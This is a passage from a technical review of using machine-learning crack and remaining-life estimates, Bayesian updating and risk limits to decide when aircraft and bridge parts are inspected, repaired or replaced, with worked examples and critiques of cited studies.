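In the wing example, the classifier gave 90% for a sound hole, 8% for a fatigue crack and 2% for corrosion. Suppose that a crack has a 1 in 500 chance of causing failure before the next scheduled visit, corrosion 1 in 5,000 and a sound hole 1 in a million. The failure probability is then

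0.08 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.0002 + 0.90 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000165

or about 1.6 in 10,000, so the airline should repair the hole. If the classifier had given 4% for a crack instead of 8%, the result would be about 0.8 in 10,000 and the aircraft would keep flying. A classifier that is wrong by a factor of two could therefore reverse the decision, even though both 4% and 8% sound like "probably fine". The chance that a crack leads to failure matters just as much, and it comes from crack growth calculations rather than from the classifier.

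When failure is severe enough, engineers also need something different from a classifier. Hughes and colleagues reran the test with different utilities for failure. When that utility was −450 or worse, any damage justified maintenance, so naming the wrong member no longer affected the decision. The decision then depended on the probability that the structure was sound. Their detector put this at 99.7% whenever the strains looked normal, so the probability of damage was still 0.3%. If more than one damaged truss in 30 failed in the next step, the failure probability would be above 1 in 10,000 even after a normal reading, and the program would order maintenance every time.

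### Decisions over time

An airline repeatedly chooses whether to repair a part now or wait. Waiting can often save money because a repair during a planned hangar visit costs less than one that takes the aircraft out of service tonight. Suppose the repair costs €25,000 tonight or €5,000 at a visit 200 flights from now, and a failure would cost €250 million. Waiting saves €20,000, so it pays as long as the chance of failure during those 200 flights is below 20,000 / 250,000,000, or 8 in 100,000. The airline can also change its mind as new readings arrive.

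Engineers describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes. "Partially observable" means that nobody sees the crack directly, and "Markov" means that its next state depends only on its present state and on what the airline does. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state of the part. After each period the planner moves the belief forward with a crack growth model and then corrects it with the new sensor readings, using Bayes' rule. In a simplified form, the lowest expected cost from now on is

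V(b) = min { cost of acting now, expected cost of waiting one period + γ(1 − q) E[V(b′)] }

Here b is the present belief, q the chance of failure during the period, b′ the belief after the next readings, and γ a factor that discounts later costs. The formula is recursive, so engineers usually solve it backwards from the end of the part's service life.

The amount of calculation increases quickly with the number of possible states and readings. The model of damage growth is also hard to check. Hughes and colleagues point out that every repair cuts short the record of how the damage would have developed, so the data needed to test the model may never exist. Hughes, Gardner and Worden suggest pooling data from similar structures, such as a fleet of one aircraft type, to make up for the missing data.

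*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by considering only one kind of rule, closing the bridge when its predicted failure risk exceeds a threshold. In each period, the program simulates many possible futures and finds the threshold with the lowest average cost. The threshold only determines when each simulated future stops, so the program can compare every candidate threshold using the same set of simulations. It repeats this when new readings arrive, and the threshold changes with the estimated damage and its uncertainty.

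The evidence comes from two bridges. On a steel lifting bridge in Sweden, a truss member had cracked, and the best probability thresholds for the two closest strain gauges were about 6 in 10,000. Adjusting the threshold over time gave an expected cost of €1.287 million, compared with €3.31 million for a fixed threshold. The adjusted threshold would have triggered a warning in month 24, while the fixed one would have taken 50 months or more. On a cable-stayed bridge in China, the method gave a warning for one cable in month 53, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year of monitoring. The method gave no warning for a healthy neighbouring cable.

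These results are weaker than they look. The costs come from the study's own cost model, not from money anyone spent or saved. In the Swedish test, the "future" readings were real readings from later dates, which a bridge manager would not have had. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their updating rule lowers the model's uncertainty with every new batch of data, even when the data are anomalous. On an aircraft that could be dangerous, since an odd reading ought to raise the uncertainty. The study has only one damaged part on each bridge, too few to estimate how often the warnings would be false.

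### Choosing a replacement date

When a part can't be repaired in place, the decision is when to replace it. Replacing it just before its average predicted life runs out can be too late, as an example from Lee and Mitici (2022), *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, shows. Their model predicted that one simulated jet engine would last 16.87 more flights on average. The true number was close, at 14, but an airline that planned a replacement for the 16th flight would have had an engine failure first. The model's full distribution gave a more than 45% chance that the engine would fail in fewer than 14 flights.

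Lee and Mitici suggest that a planner who saw this distribution would choose the 12th flight, the most likely date of failure. That would have worked for this engine, but it is a poor rule. No single flight had more than an 8% chance, so the distribution gave at least a 29% chance of failure before the 12th flight. Their actual method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulation which replacement decisions lead to low costs. It cost 29.3% less than replacing engines at their average predicted life and prevented 95.6% of unscheduled maintenance. That is a weak baseline, because many engines fail before they reach the average.

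Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics*, (RUL is remaining useful life) object that reinforcement learning gives little insight into why it picks a date. They use an explicit formula instead. For an engine that has already made k flights, they choose the number of further flights, t, that gives the lowest long-run cost per flight:

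cost per flight = [c_f F + c_r (1 − F)] / [k + expected further flights]

In one paper's worked example, an engine has made 100 flights and has a 14% chance of failing before a planned replacement five flights from now. Its expected total life is 104.71 flights. The costs used later in the paper are 10 for a planned replacement and 50 for a failure. With those costs, waiting has an expected cost of 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 50 = 15.6, which is 15.6 / 104.71, or 0.149 per flight. Replacing the engine now costs 10 / 100, or 0.100 per flight, so it is the cheaper choice.

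The formula implies a threshold like the one for the truss. For an engine that lasts 250 flights, flying once more saves about 0.04 by spreading the engine's cost over an extra flight, but it risks an extra cost of 40 if the engine fails. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the chance of failure on the next flight reaches about 0.04 / 40, or 1 in 1,000. In most of the examples that Mitici and colleagues tabulate, the best replacement date was close to the lower end of the 99% interval for remaining life, so wider intervals led to earlier replacements.

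A real airline also has to fit replacements into hangar visits. Mitici and colleagues added a planner that handles 50 engines, allows one replacement a day and can buy an extra slot at a cost of 10. On day 791, one engine had a 7.7% chance of failing before the next suitable slot, on day 815. A failure costs 50, so the expected failure cost was 50 × 0.077 = 3.85 (the paper prints 7.7). That was less than the price of an extra slot, so the planner waited. Ten days later the chance had risen to 26.5% and the expected cost to 13.25, and the planner bought a slot that same day.

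They simulated ten years of operation 10,000 times, using NASA's C-MAPSS engine data:

| Measure | Replacement by age | Replacement by predicted life |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 50 engines | about 62 per decade | 26 in all 10,000 decades |
| Number of replacements | baseline | 32% fewer |
| Total cost | baseline | 53% lower |

Failures fell because the planner replaced engines early and bought about 30 extra slots per decade. Perfect knowledge of each engine's life would have cut the cost by only another 14%.

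Twenty-six failures in 10,000 decades is one failure per roughly 70 million simulated flights. This falls far short of demonstrating safety, because the simulation repeatedly reused the same 141 engine histories. The 53% saving also depends on the age-based schedule used for comparison. That schedule used the same costs and so allowed 62 failures a decade, which no airline would tolerate for a safety-critical part.

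The assumption that a failure costs five times as much as a replacement may be reasonable for many engine faults, since a twin-engined airliner can land on one engine, but that ratio is far too low for a wing spar. If a failure cost 10,000 times as much as a replacement, the best time to replace the part would be when the chance of failure on the next flight reached about 4 in 10 million. The smallest nonzero chance that the model of Mitici and colleagues can give is 1 in 1,000, because it runs the network 1,000 times with dropout and gives each predicted life an equal probability. With costs like these, the formula therefore amounts to choosing the shortest of the 1,000 predictions.

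Even the shortest predicted life can be too long. One engine in the study had 55 flights left when all 1,000 predictions lay between 62 and 123. The formula's best maintenance date was 65 flights away, ten flights after the engine would fail. Setting a higher cost for failure would not have moved the date to before the failure, because the formula multiplies that cost by the probability of failure, and the model gave failure within 55 flights a probability of zero. Later readings corrected the prediction about 40 flights before the engine failed. A faulty sensor on a structural part might prevent such a correction.

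### The price of a life

The ratio of 10,000 in these calculations depends on the value placed on a life. The bridge study uses €1.67 million per death. At that value, the loss of 150 people comes to about €250 million, or 10,000 times the €25,000 repair above, without counting the aircraft. A planner who valued a life at €10 million would get a threshold of 1 in 60,000 for the same wing. Hughes and colleagues say that the literature has no formal method for setting such values, and they call the problem both technical and ethical.

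The choice has uncomfortable consequences even when everyone agrees on the price. A freighter with two pilots and the same crack would have a threshold of about 1 in 130 if the planner counts only the people on board. The formula would let the pilots face 75 times the risk because fewer people are on the aircraft. A busy season could also raise the threshold. If cancelled flights raised the cost of the repair from €25,000 to €5 million, a passenger aircraft could fly with a 2% chance of failure and still satisfy the formula.

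Chadha, Ramancha and colleagues (2023), in *The modeling of risk perception in the use of structural health monitoring*, argue that different decision-makers attach different importance to the same loss, and that a maintenance method should allow for this. Their example is a lock gate on the Ohio River, where a gap of up to 180 inches (4.6 m) can open underwater between the gate and its wall. They simulated readings from 46 strain gauges, estimated the gap, and compared doing nothing with shutting the lock to inspect and repair it. They use a logarithmic function to convert the costs into the importance that a particular person attaches to them, and model an organisation as a weighted average of the people in it.

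A modest aversion to large losses has a big effect when the losses differ by a factor of 10,000. If a planner weighs a loss of x as x to the power 1.2, for example, a failure counts about 63,000 times as much as a repair, and the threshold falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 63,000. An airline has good reason for such aversion, since a crash might bankrupt it. Chadha and colleagues note that nuclear operators have to be extremely averse to a meltdown because it would harm the public.

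A maintenance manager who likes taking risks would keep the same wing, with the same reading, in service longer than a cautious one would. Passengers carry most of the risk but have no say in the manager's attitude to it. Averaging the attitudes of the staff would make decisions more consistent, but passengers would still have no say. An airline can reasonably let its attitude to risk guide how it spends its own money, or make it more cautious than the rules demand, but that attitude is a bad reason to be less cautious.

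### Lowest cost under a cap

Safety regulation generally sets limits. The US damage-tolerance rule, for example, doesn't relax its requirements when inspections are expensive. One reason for using limits is that the airline pays for the repair while other people bear most of the harm from a crash. Another is that a regulator can check whether an estimated failure probability is below a limit without first agreeing with the airline on the monetary value of a life. Hughes and colleagues criticise planning to a fixed safety level because it doesn't necessarily find the lowest overall cost, but for aircraft the possible extra cost is justified.

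A limit alone doesn't tell the airline which of several safe actions to choose, or when to go beyond the minimum. The two approaches fit together in one rule:

choose the action a with the lowest expected cost E[C(a)], among the actions with failure probability p(a) ≤ p_max

In this invented example for the wing hole, a failure costs €250 million and the cap is 1 in 100,000 for the period up to the next planned hangar visit:

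| Action | Direct cost | Failure probability | Expected failure cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly until the planned visit | €0 | 5 in 100,000 | €12,500 | €12,500 |
| Repair within a few days | €25,000 | 0.4 in 100,000 | €1,000 | €26,000 |
| Ground and repair now | €60,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 | €250 | €60,250 |

If the airline considered only expected cost, it would keep flying. Doing so would exceed the cap, so the airline repairs the hole within a few days. If no repair met the cap, the aircraft would have to stay on the ground until one did.

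Under the cap, the failure cost can still make the decision stricter, but it can never relax the cap. Suppose the quick repair cost only €5,000. It would then have the lowest total cost, €6,000, and the airline should do it even if the cap allowed the aircraft to fly without it. A moving threshold like the one in the bridge study could work the same way on an aircraft, as long as it never rose above the legal limit.

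A cap still puts an implied price on lives. In the table, the airline spends €25,000 to reduce the failure probability by 4.6 in 100,000, or about €540 million for each aircraft saved. With 150 people on board, that is €3.6 million per person, more than twice the figure in the bridge study. Caps may be easier to agree on because nobody has to state this price. When a repair is very expensive, the price can be enormous, and critics can fairly ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

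The cap sets the last acceptable flight, and the part is replaced in the cheapest slot before it, according to the cost formula. A strict cap will usually determine the replacement date, because the cheapest date in the engine study came when the chance of failure on the next flight was around 1 in 1,000, and numerical limits for aircraft structures are far lower.

The rule also does not specify which probability to compare with the cap when the models disagree. Suppose four networks in an ensemble estimate the failure probability at 0.1 in 100,000 and the fifth estimates it at 4 in 100,000. The average is 0.88 in 100,000, which is below the cap in the table, although the fifth estimate is four times the cap. Expected utility uses only the average, so the disagreement matters only as a reason to gather more information before deciding. A cautious regulator might instead compare the highest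 estimate with the cap, and accept that some sound aircraft will stay on the ground.

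## How does monitoring change the estimated chance of failure in flight?

A cap on the failure probability is useful only if someone can calculate that probability. The earlier wing example assumed that a crack had a 1 in 500 chance of causing failure before the next visit. Engineers calculate such probabilities with structural risk analysis, which combines what they know about the crack, the metal and the loads. A model that measures cracks improves only their knowledge of the crack.

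### Three things that vary

A cracked part breaks when the stress intensity at the tip of the crack reaches the metal's fracture toughness, its resistance to a crack running through it. In the symbols of the Paris law, this happens when

Y σ √(πa) ≥ K_c

where σ is the highest stress during the flight and K_c is the toughness. A hole with a crack of length a therefore breaks if the stress rises above K_c / (Y √(πa)).

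A fixed critical length of 5 mm assumes one value for the toughness and one for the stress. If the toughness is 10% lower than assumed, or the stress 10% higher, the critical length drops to about 4.1 mm. Differences of this size are common. Tuegel (2020), in *Aircraft Structural Reliability and Risk Analysis Handbook*, lists ten toughness measurements on sheets of the same aluminium alloy, and the highest is 35% above the lowest. In a wide plate, the critical length would be 83% longer at the highest toughness than at the lowest.

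Risk analysis replaces the three fixed values with distributions. The failure probability on flight n, given that the part has survived until then, is

P(n) = ∫₀^∞ ∫₀^∞ [1 − H(K_c / (Y √(πa)))] g(K_c) fₙ(a) dK_c da

The symbols are:

- fₙ(a), the probability density of the crack length a just before flight n;
- g(K_c), the probability density of the toughness;
- H(σ), the probability that the highest stress during one flight is no more than σ, so that 1 − H is the chance of exceeding it;
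- Y, the correction for the shape of the part.

For each pair of crack length and toughness, the formula takes the chance that one flight has a stress high enough to break the part, then averages these chances, weighting each pair by how likely it is. In this version, only fₙ changes from flight to flight, because the crack grows while the metal and the weather stay much the same. Surviving earlier flights is also mild evidence that the part is not among the weakest, so a careful analysis removes the combinations that would already have failed.

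Engineers can also estimate the probability of failure by simulation. They draw a random crack, toughness and stress many times and count the failures. This is easy to understand but slow for rare events, since a probability of 1 in 10 million produces on average one failure in 10 million draws. Tuegel's examples use far fewer draws and fit a curve to the earliest failures to extend the result to smaller probabilities. Engineers can also use importance sampling, which draws dangerous combinations more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

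### A 2 mm crack

Suppose the model estimates that the crack at the wing hole is 2 mm. The example below keeps the toughness fixed and adds invented load figures. On one flight in 10,000, the peak stress is high enough to break a hole with a 5 mm crack. The chance of a higher peak falls tenfold for each further 10% of that stress.

Breaking a hole with a 2 mm crack takes 58% more stress than breaking one with a 5 mm crack. If the crack were known to be 2 mm long, the chance of failure on the next flight would be about 1 in 6 billion. If the model instead gives a normal distribution centered on 2 mm with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm, the chance is about 4 in 100 million, roughly 250 times higher. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the crack is longer than estimated. Cracks around 3.5 mm contribute the most, because longer cracks are too unlikely and shorter ones leave the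 hole too strong.

A stated standard deviation of 0.6 mm may be wrong, so the table also shows the same calculation with a true standard deviation of 0.9 mm. It includes a lognormal distribution as well, which has the same average and standard deviation but a longer tail towards large cracks.

| Distribution of crack length | Standard deviation | Chance that the crack is already 5 mm or longer | Chance of failure on the next flight |
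|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 mm | 3 in 10 million | 0.4 in 10 million |
| Normal | 0.9 mm | 4 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Lognormal | 0.6 mm | 5 in 10,000 | 4 in 10 million |
| Lognormal | 0.9 mm | 9 in 1,000 | 250 in 10 million |

With the normal distribution, raising the standard deviation by half, from 0.6 mm to 0.9 mm, makes a critical crack about 1,500 times more likely, because a 5 mm crack is then 3.3 standard deviations from the estimate instead of five. Changing the distribution's shape while leaving the standard deviation at 0.6 mm makes a critical crack about 1,900 times more likely. The failure probability increases less, by factors of 12 and 10 respectively, because it also includes the risk from cracks shorter than 5 mm, but these increases are still enough to change a decision.

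The estimate is 2 mm in all four rows, so a measure of the model's average error would not distinguish between them. Checking the model's 95% intervals would also reveal little about the distribution's shape, because those intervals end about two standard deviations from the estimate. Directly checking the first row's chance of 3 in 10 million would take tens of millions of cracks of known length. It is easier to test whether the stated spread is right for ordinary errors, and the later section on checking uncertainty explains how.

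Tuegel warns against using the normal distribution for crack sizes in a population of parts. The standard deviation of crack sizes is typically larger than their mean, so a normal distribution would give many cracks a negative length. Even in the example, the normal distribution with a 0.9 mm standard deviation gives a 1.3% chance of a negative length. Long-tailed distributions have the opposite fault, and Tuegel points out that the Weibull distribution, another common choice, allows a starting flaw larger than the part. Some analysts prefer the beta distribution, which has an upper bound.

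In his handbook, he also tests how much such assumptions matter. For an example of a hole under fighter loads, he calculated the flight hours until the failure probability reached 1 in 10 million per flight, using 18 combinations of distributions for toughness, starting flaw size and peak stress. Seventeen gave between about 4,400 and 7,800 hours. The other, which combined wide scatter in toughness and flaw size with large flaws and high stresses, gave 1,500. Its fitted curve also looks quite different from the other 17, so some of the gap may come from the fitting.

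The most important input was the shape of the distribution of starting flaws. Increasing its shape parameter from 0.324 to 0.424, which means less scatter, raised the average life from about 4,000 to 7,600 hours.

### An uncertain probability

Engineers often replace a slow physical calculation with a learned model, whose errors then also affect the estimated failure probability. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, a general engineering paper, Tootchi and Du (2025) warn that treating such a model's prediction as exact can understate the chance of failure. They propose calculating the failure probability for several possible values of the model's error, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each value is.

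The same averaging applies when engineers do not know the true standard deviation. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it is 0.9 mm instead of 0.6 mm, and that the normal shape is right. The failure probability on the next flight is then

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4.7 ≈ 1.2 in 10 million

About three quarters of the total comes from the less likely standard deviation. Using only the more likely one would have underestimated the total by a factor of three.

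### Programs and limits

The best-known software for these calculations in the United States is PROF. The University of Dayton Research Institute developed it with Air Force money to support the Air Force's aircraft structural integrity program, according to SwRI's *PROF Risk Analysis Training Course*. The University of Dayton's *PRobability Of Failure (PROF) Software* explains that a basic run covers a population of similar locations, such as the same hole on many wings, and gives the failure probability per flight as flight hours accumulate. The inputs include the distributions of crack size and peak stress, a crack growth curve and the probability of detection.

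Other programs do similar work. Swiss engineers have used SMART|DT on a flap hinge in the wing of the F/A-18 fighter and compared the results with those from PROF and a Canadian program. DARWIN, from the Southwest Research Institute, calculates the risk of fracture in rotating engine parts.

The programs that estimate the chance of failure in a single flight may not all calculate the same thing. *Single Flight Probability of Failure in Probabilistic Damage Tolerance Analysis* notes that engineers have recommended this measure for decades without agreeing on a standard definition, and that a shortage of worked benchmarks makes the software hard to validate. An airline and a regulator that use a limit on this probability therefore have to agree on how to calculate it as well as on the number.

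The U.S. Air Force published widely used limits in MIL-STD-1530C, the 2005 revision of its structural standard:

- At or below 1 in 10 million per flight, the probability of catastrophic failure is adequate for long-term operation.
- Above 1 in 100,000 per flight, it should be considered unacceptable.
- Between the two, engineers should consider reducing the risk by inspection, repair, replacement, modification or restrictions on how the aircraft flies.

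The Department of Defense (2016) has since issued revision D. Tuegel's handbook, published four years later, still uses 1 in 10 million as its reference level.

Under these limits, the first row of the table is adequate, the next two are between adequate and unacceptable, and the last is unacceptable, so the same 2 mm estimate can lead to any of the three outcomes. The limits apply to the aircraft's whole structure, so a single hole can account for only part of the allowed failure probability. A hundred independent holes like the one in the first row would together have a failure probability of about 4 in a million.

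The US Air Force also sorts hazards into classes that determine who may accept the risk. Its *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) rates a catastrophic hazard as medium if its probability per flight is below 1 in a million, serious from there up to 1 in 100,000, and high above that. In the version that Tuegel reproduces, the manager of the aircraft programme can accept a medium risk, while a high one needs a senior acquisition official. The first three rows of the table all count as medium, so this scheme is coarser than the limits in the structural standard. The 2020 document also calls for engineers to record when they expect a hazard to change class, as a growing crack eventually will.

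For civil engines, the FAA's guidance on rotor damage tolerance sets a target of about one failure in a billion flight cycles for a single rotor part. For problems that appear in airliners already in service, the agency has a separate method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. It estimates both the expected number of accidents across the fleet and the risk to an individual, because a small risk per flight can add up over thousands of aircraft.

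A limit on the chance of failure can also be divided among events that must all happen for the structure to fail. In an example from AFGROW, the chance of sudden damage, such as cracks linking up across two bays of a fuselage joint, is 1 in 1,000. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 10 million, the damaged structure must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Many small cracks near the joint can raise the chance to that limit without threatening the undamaged structure, and one proposal defines the onset of widespread fatigue damage as the point when this happens.

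### Adding a sensor reading

Before a sensor reading arrives, engineers already have a distribution of crack length from the growth calculation and past inspections. Bayes' rule combines it with the reading x:

f(a | x) = p(x | a) f(a) / ∫ p(x | a′) f(a′) da′

Here f(a) is the distribution before the reading and p(x | a) is the chance of getting that reading if the crack has length a. The integral in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

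Suppose the growth calculation gives 1.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and the sensor model gives 2 mm with 0.6 mm. If both distributions are normal and their errors are independent, each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

combined estimate = (1.5 / 0.25 + 2 / 0.36) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.36) ≈ 1.7 mm

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(1 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.36) ≈ 0.38 mm

The combined distribution is narrower than either of the originals and gives a chance of about 5 in a billion billion that the crack is already 5 mm long. That figure is not credible, because the chance that a mechanic connected the sensor to the wrong hole is far higher. Engineers can allow for such faults by adding a small probability that the reading carries no information, and by using a distribution with a longer tail for the growth calculation.

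If engineers treat repeated readings as independent, they will underestimate the uncertainty even more, because 100 readings would cut the calculated standard deviation from 0.6 mm to 0.06 mm. The calculation needs a separate term for errors that the readings share, such as those from a loose sensor, which does not shrink as readings accumulate.

Another mistake is to use the model's output directly as p(x | a). A network that gives a distribution of crack length has already absorbed the mix of cracks in its training data. If most of the laboratory specimens had long cracks, its estimates lean towards long cracks even when the signal is ambiguous. Engineers can correct for this by dividing out the training mix:

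f(a | x) ∝ q(a | x) f(a) / q(a)

where q(a | x) is the network's output and q(a) is the distribution of crack lengths in the training data. If the training lengths were spread evenly, q(a) is constant and the correction makes no difference. The correction assumes that a crack of a given length produces the same signals on the aircraft as in the laboratory.

A classifier's estimate can be far off if cracks were more or less common in its training data than in the fleet. Suppose that half the training examples were cracked and the network gives an 8% chance of a crack. In a fleet where one hole in 1,000 has a crack, the corrected chance is about 9 in 100,000. An airline that used the 8% would carry out many unnecessary repairs. If the training set contained too few cracks, the network would underestimate the chance of a crack, and the airline would leave cracked parts in service.

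### An inspection that finds nothing

A clean inspection is also evidence, although it does not prove that the hole is sound. If POD(a) is the probability of detecting a crack of length a, then after an inspection that finds nothing

f(a | nothing found) = [1 − POD(a)] f(a) / ∫ [1 − POD(a′)] f(a′) da′

Long cracks lose most of their probability because inspectors would probably have found them. Short cracks keep most of theirs.

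In the wing example, suppose inspectors check the hole after the model has estimated a crack length of 2 mm with a standard deviation of 0.9 mm. The inspection finds 90% of cracks that are 1.5 mm long, 97% at 2 mm and 99.9% at 5 mm. It has about a 15% chance of finding nothing. If so, the estimated average crack length falls from 2 mm to about 0.8 mm, and the estimated chance of a crack of 5 mm or more falls from 4 in 10,000 to about 2 in a million.

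This result assumes that the detection curve approaches 100% as cracks get longer, as it does in most of the usual formulas. If there is also a 1% chance that inspectors miss a crack of any size, because they checked the wrong hole or sealant covered it, the chance of a critical crack after a clean inspection is about 3 in 100,000, more than ten times higher. That 1% barely changes the middle of the detection curve, but it determines the chance of missing the long cracks that matter most. Tuegel also cautions that a detection curve from one component may not hold for another, even with the same type of sensor.

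If inspectors find a crack, mechanics repair it, and the analysis needs a new distribution of flaw sizes for the repaired hole. Tuegel observes that organisations do not want to pay for large test programmes on repaired structure, so analysts often reuse the distribution for new parts. His example assumes that repaired holes are slightly worse, with more scatter and a typical flaw of about 0.019 mm instead of 0.014 mm, because a repair may take place in less controlled conditions than those in a factory. He recommends trying several distributions to see whether the choice changes how the fleet should be managed.

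### The next inspection date

After each reading or inspection, engineers use crack growth to project the crack-size distribution forward. According to AFGROW, PROF does this with the crack growth curve from the ordinary damage-tolerance analysis, and adjusts the distribution at each inspection to allow for detection and repair. With m = 2, cracks in the wing example grow by about 10.6% every 1,000 flights, so the mean and standard deviation do too. Over 3,000 flights, a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 0.6 mm grow to 2.7 mm and 0.8 mm, and the chance that the crack is already critical rises from 3 in 10 million to about 2 in 1,000.

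The next inspection is due before the failure probability per flight reaches the limit. With the loads assumed above, a limit of 1 in 10 million and a normal distribution, the dates are:

| Standard deviation of the 2 mm estimate | Inspection due |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | after about 2,700 flights |
| 0.6 mm | after about 700 flights |
| 0.9 mm | now |

If the uncertainty were ignored, the 2 mm estimate would allow 9,100 flights before the crack became critical, and the usual factor of two would put the inspection after about 4,600. The risk calculation puts the inspection much earlier in all three cases. Halving the standard deviation from 0.6 mm to 0.3 mm nearly quadruples the interval, so a more precise sensor could pay for itself by reducing the number of inspections. An airline may still repair the hole before the inspection is due if the repair threshold is reached first.

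These dates are optimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the growth rate were known. Load records from the aircraft can reduce the uncertainty in that rate even when no sensor measures the crack.

According to AFGROW, engineers also use risk analysis for ageing structures with many small cracks, where conservative assumptions about the condition of each part would require impractically frequent inspections. The risk calculation may then allow a longer interval between inspections, which makes an error in the tail of the distribution more dangerous.

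### Evidence from aircraft

Two studies from 2025 apply learned models and uncertainty estimates to aircraft fatigue, but neither measured a crack.

Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, worked at the Technical University of Madrid and Airbus Defence and Space. They predicted the number of flights until a detectable crack starts at 38 locations on the wing of a tactical aircraft. The conventional method simulates the airflow and the stresses for every part of a mission, which takes a lot of computing and staff time. Their pipeline replaces most of that work with three steps:

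1. A neural network estimates the stresses at each location from flight conditions such as altitude, airspeed and flap setting. Simple quadratic formulas do this for taxiing.
2. Two more networks estimate the fatigue damage. One covers the large stress cycle that every flight causes between ground and air, and the other covers gusts and manoeuvres.
3. Miner's rule, which adds up the damage from all the stress cycles, converts the total into a number of flights.

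The researchers had data for seven missions. At each location they trained the networks on five, used one for tuning and tested on the remaining one. The median error in predicted life was 3.6%, but a few badly wrong predictions for very long lives, including one that was off by 425%, raised the average to 11.4%. For lives between 1,000 and a million flights, the average error was 4.0% and the largest was 17.7%. Ladrón and colleagues argue that large errors in very long lives matter less for safety.

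The uncertainty estimate is the error that about 95% of the predictions in the tuning data stayed within, which was ±13.5%. This interval contained 95.24% of the test values in the same range of lives, though that coverage figure has an uncertainty range of 88% to 99%.

The paper describes its data as real fatigue data, but the fatigue lives it used as correct answers came from the conventional calculation. The ±13.5% therefore measures how closely the networks reproduce that calculation, not how accurately they predict when a real wing would crack. The conventional method accounts for the natural scatter between wings with separate scatter factors. An airline that used ±13.5% as the uncertainty in a wing's actual life would leave out most of the uncertainty.

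The test was also easier than some uses would be, because all 38 locations appeared in the training data. The results therefore do not show how well the pipeline would work on a new part of the wing. The ±13.5% applies to lives between 1,000 and a million flights, and a user could judge whether a part falls in that range only from its predicted life. The researchers also tuned the networks on the same data they used to set the interval, which may make the interval slightly too narrow. The pipeline is probably best used as a fast complement to the usual simulations, as the researchers propose.

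Gerhardinger, Krajček Nikolić and Domitrović (2025), in *Quantifying Operational Uncertainty in Landing Gear Fatigue*, studied the main landing gear leg of the Cessna 172, a small training aircraft that normally carries no structural sensors. They used records from 174 training flights, which list the weights of the fuel, front and rear occupants, and baggage. They calculated the fatigue damage per flight for 141 combinations of these weights with a detailed computer model of the steel leg, then fitted a quadratic formula that closely reproduced the results.

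The analysis used 10,000 random samples from the flight records to capture variation in how people load the aircraft. It also refitted the formula 200 times on resampled computer results to capture uncertainty in the formula, which was about ±3%. The predicted life ranged from 90,000 to more than 2 million flights, with a fleet average of about 410,000. The weight in the front seats had the largest influence.

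The wide range of calculated lives comes mostly from differences in loading. The study calculates life as one divided by the damage from a single flight, so 90,000 flights is roughly the life of a leg that carries the heaviest load on every flight. A real training aircraft carries a mixture of loads, so its life should be much closer to the average. The ±3% covers only uncertainty in the fitted formula. Gerhardinger and colleagues kept the metal's properties and the recorded bumps and landings fixed, and used a cautious lower-bound curve for the metal. This gives a safe estimate of typical life, but the resulting distribution cannot give a credible estimate of the chance of failure on the next flight.

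The study does show that ordinary records can add useful information about a particular aircraft. The U.S. Air Force standard applies the same principle on a larger scale. It requires engineers to update the distribution of starting flaws with inspection results, including the sizes of the cracks found and the number of places inspected, and to account for the loads recorded on each aircraft. The results help set maintenance times for individual aircraft.

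The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed this into the airframe digital twin, a computer model of one aircraft that engineers update with data from its flights and inspections. Its programme for the idea is called P2IAT, short for prognostic and probabilistic individual aircraft tracking. Babish writes in *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* that digital engineering is not new to the Air Force's structural programme. The service more broadly aims to use virtual work to replace or shorten some activities once done on real equipment.

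A digital twin follows the same steps as the wing example, so it can be wrong in the same ways. If its assumed growth rate is too low, every update starts from predicted crack lengths that are too short, and a few clean inspections will seem to confirm them. Under the 2005 standard, engineers should consider checking the flaw distribution by taking apart aircraft or components with high predicted damage. This provides measured crack lengths from the parts where the prediction matters most. Neither of the 2025 studies had such measurements.

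## When is it worth inspecting the part?

A limit on the failure probability sets the latest date for the next inspection. An airline can also inspect earlier, because the finding might prevent a failure or avoid an unnecessary repair. In decision theory, this benefit is called the value of information, the average improvement in a decision from learning a fact beforehand. An inspection is worth doing if this value exceeds its cost.

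### A perfect inspection

The calculation is simplest for an inspection that always reveals the truth. Its value is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = expected utility of deciding with the truth known − expected utility of the best decision without it

For the laboratory truss, the utilities were 15 for a truss that is operating, −285 for one that has failed and −100 for maintenance. Suppose the truss has a 20% chance of failing in the next time step if nobody repairs it, and a repair removes the risk:

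- Doing nothing is worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−285) = −45.
- Repairing is worth 15 − 100 = −85.
- Finding out first, and repairing only a truss that would fail, is worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−85) = −5.

Without an inspection, the best choice is to do nothing, at −45. A perfect inspection raises this to −5, so it is worth up to 40. The value changes with the failure probability:

| Failure probability | Do nothing | Repair | Truth known first | Value of a perfect inspection |
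|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | −85 | 14 | 2 |
| 20% | −45 | −85 | −5 | 40 |
| 33.3% | −85 | −85 | −18 | 67 |
| 60% | −165 | −85 | −45 | 40 |
| 95% | −270 | −85 | −80 | 5 |

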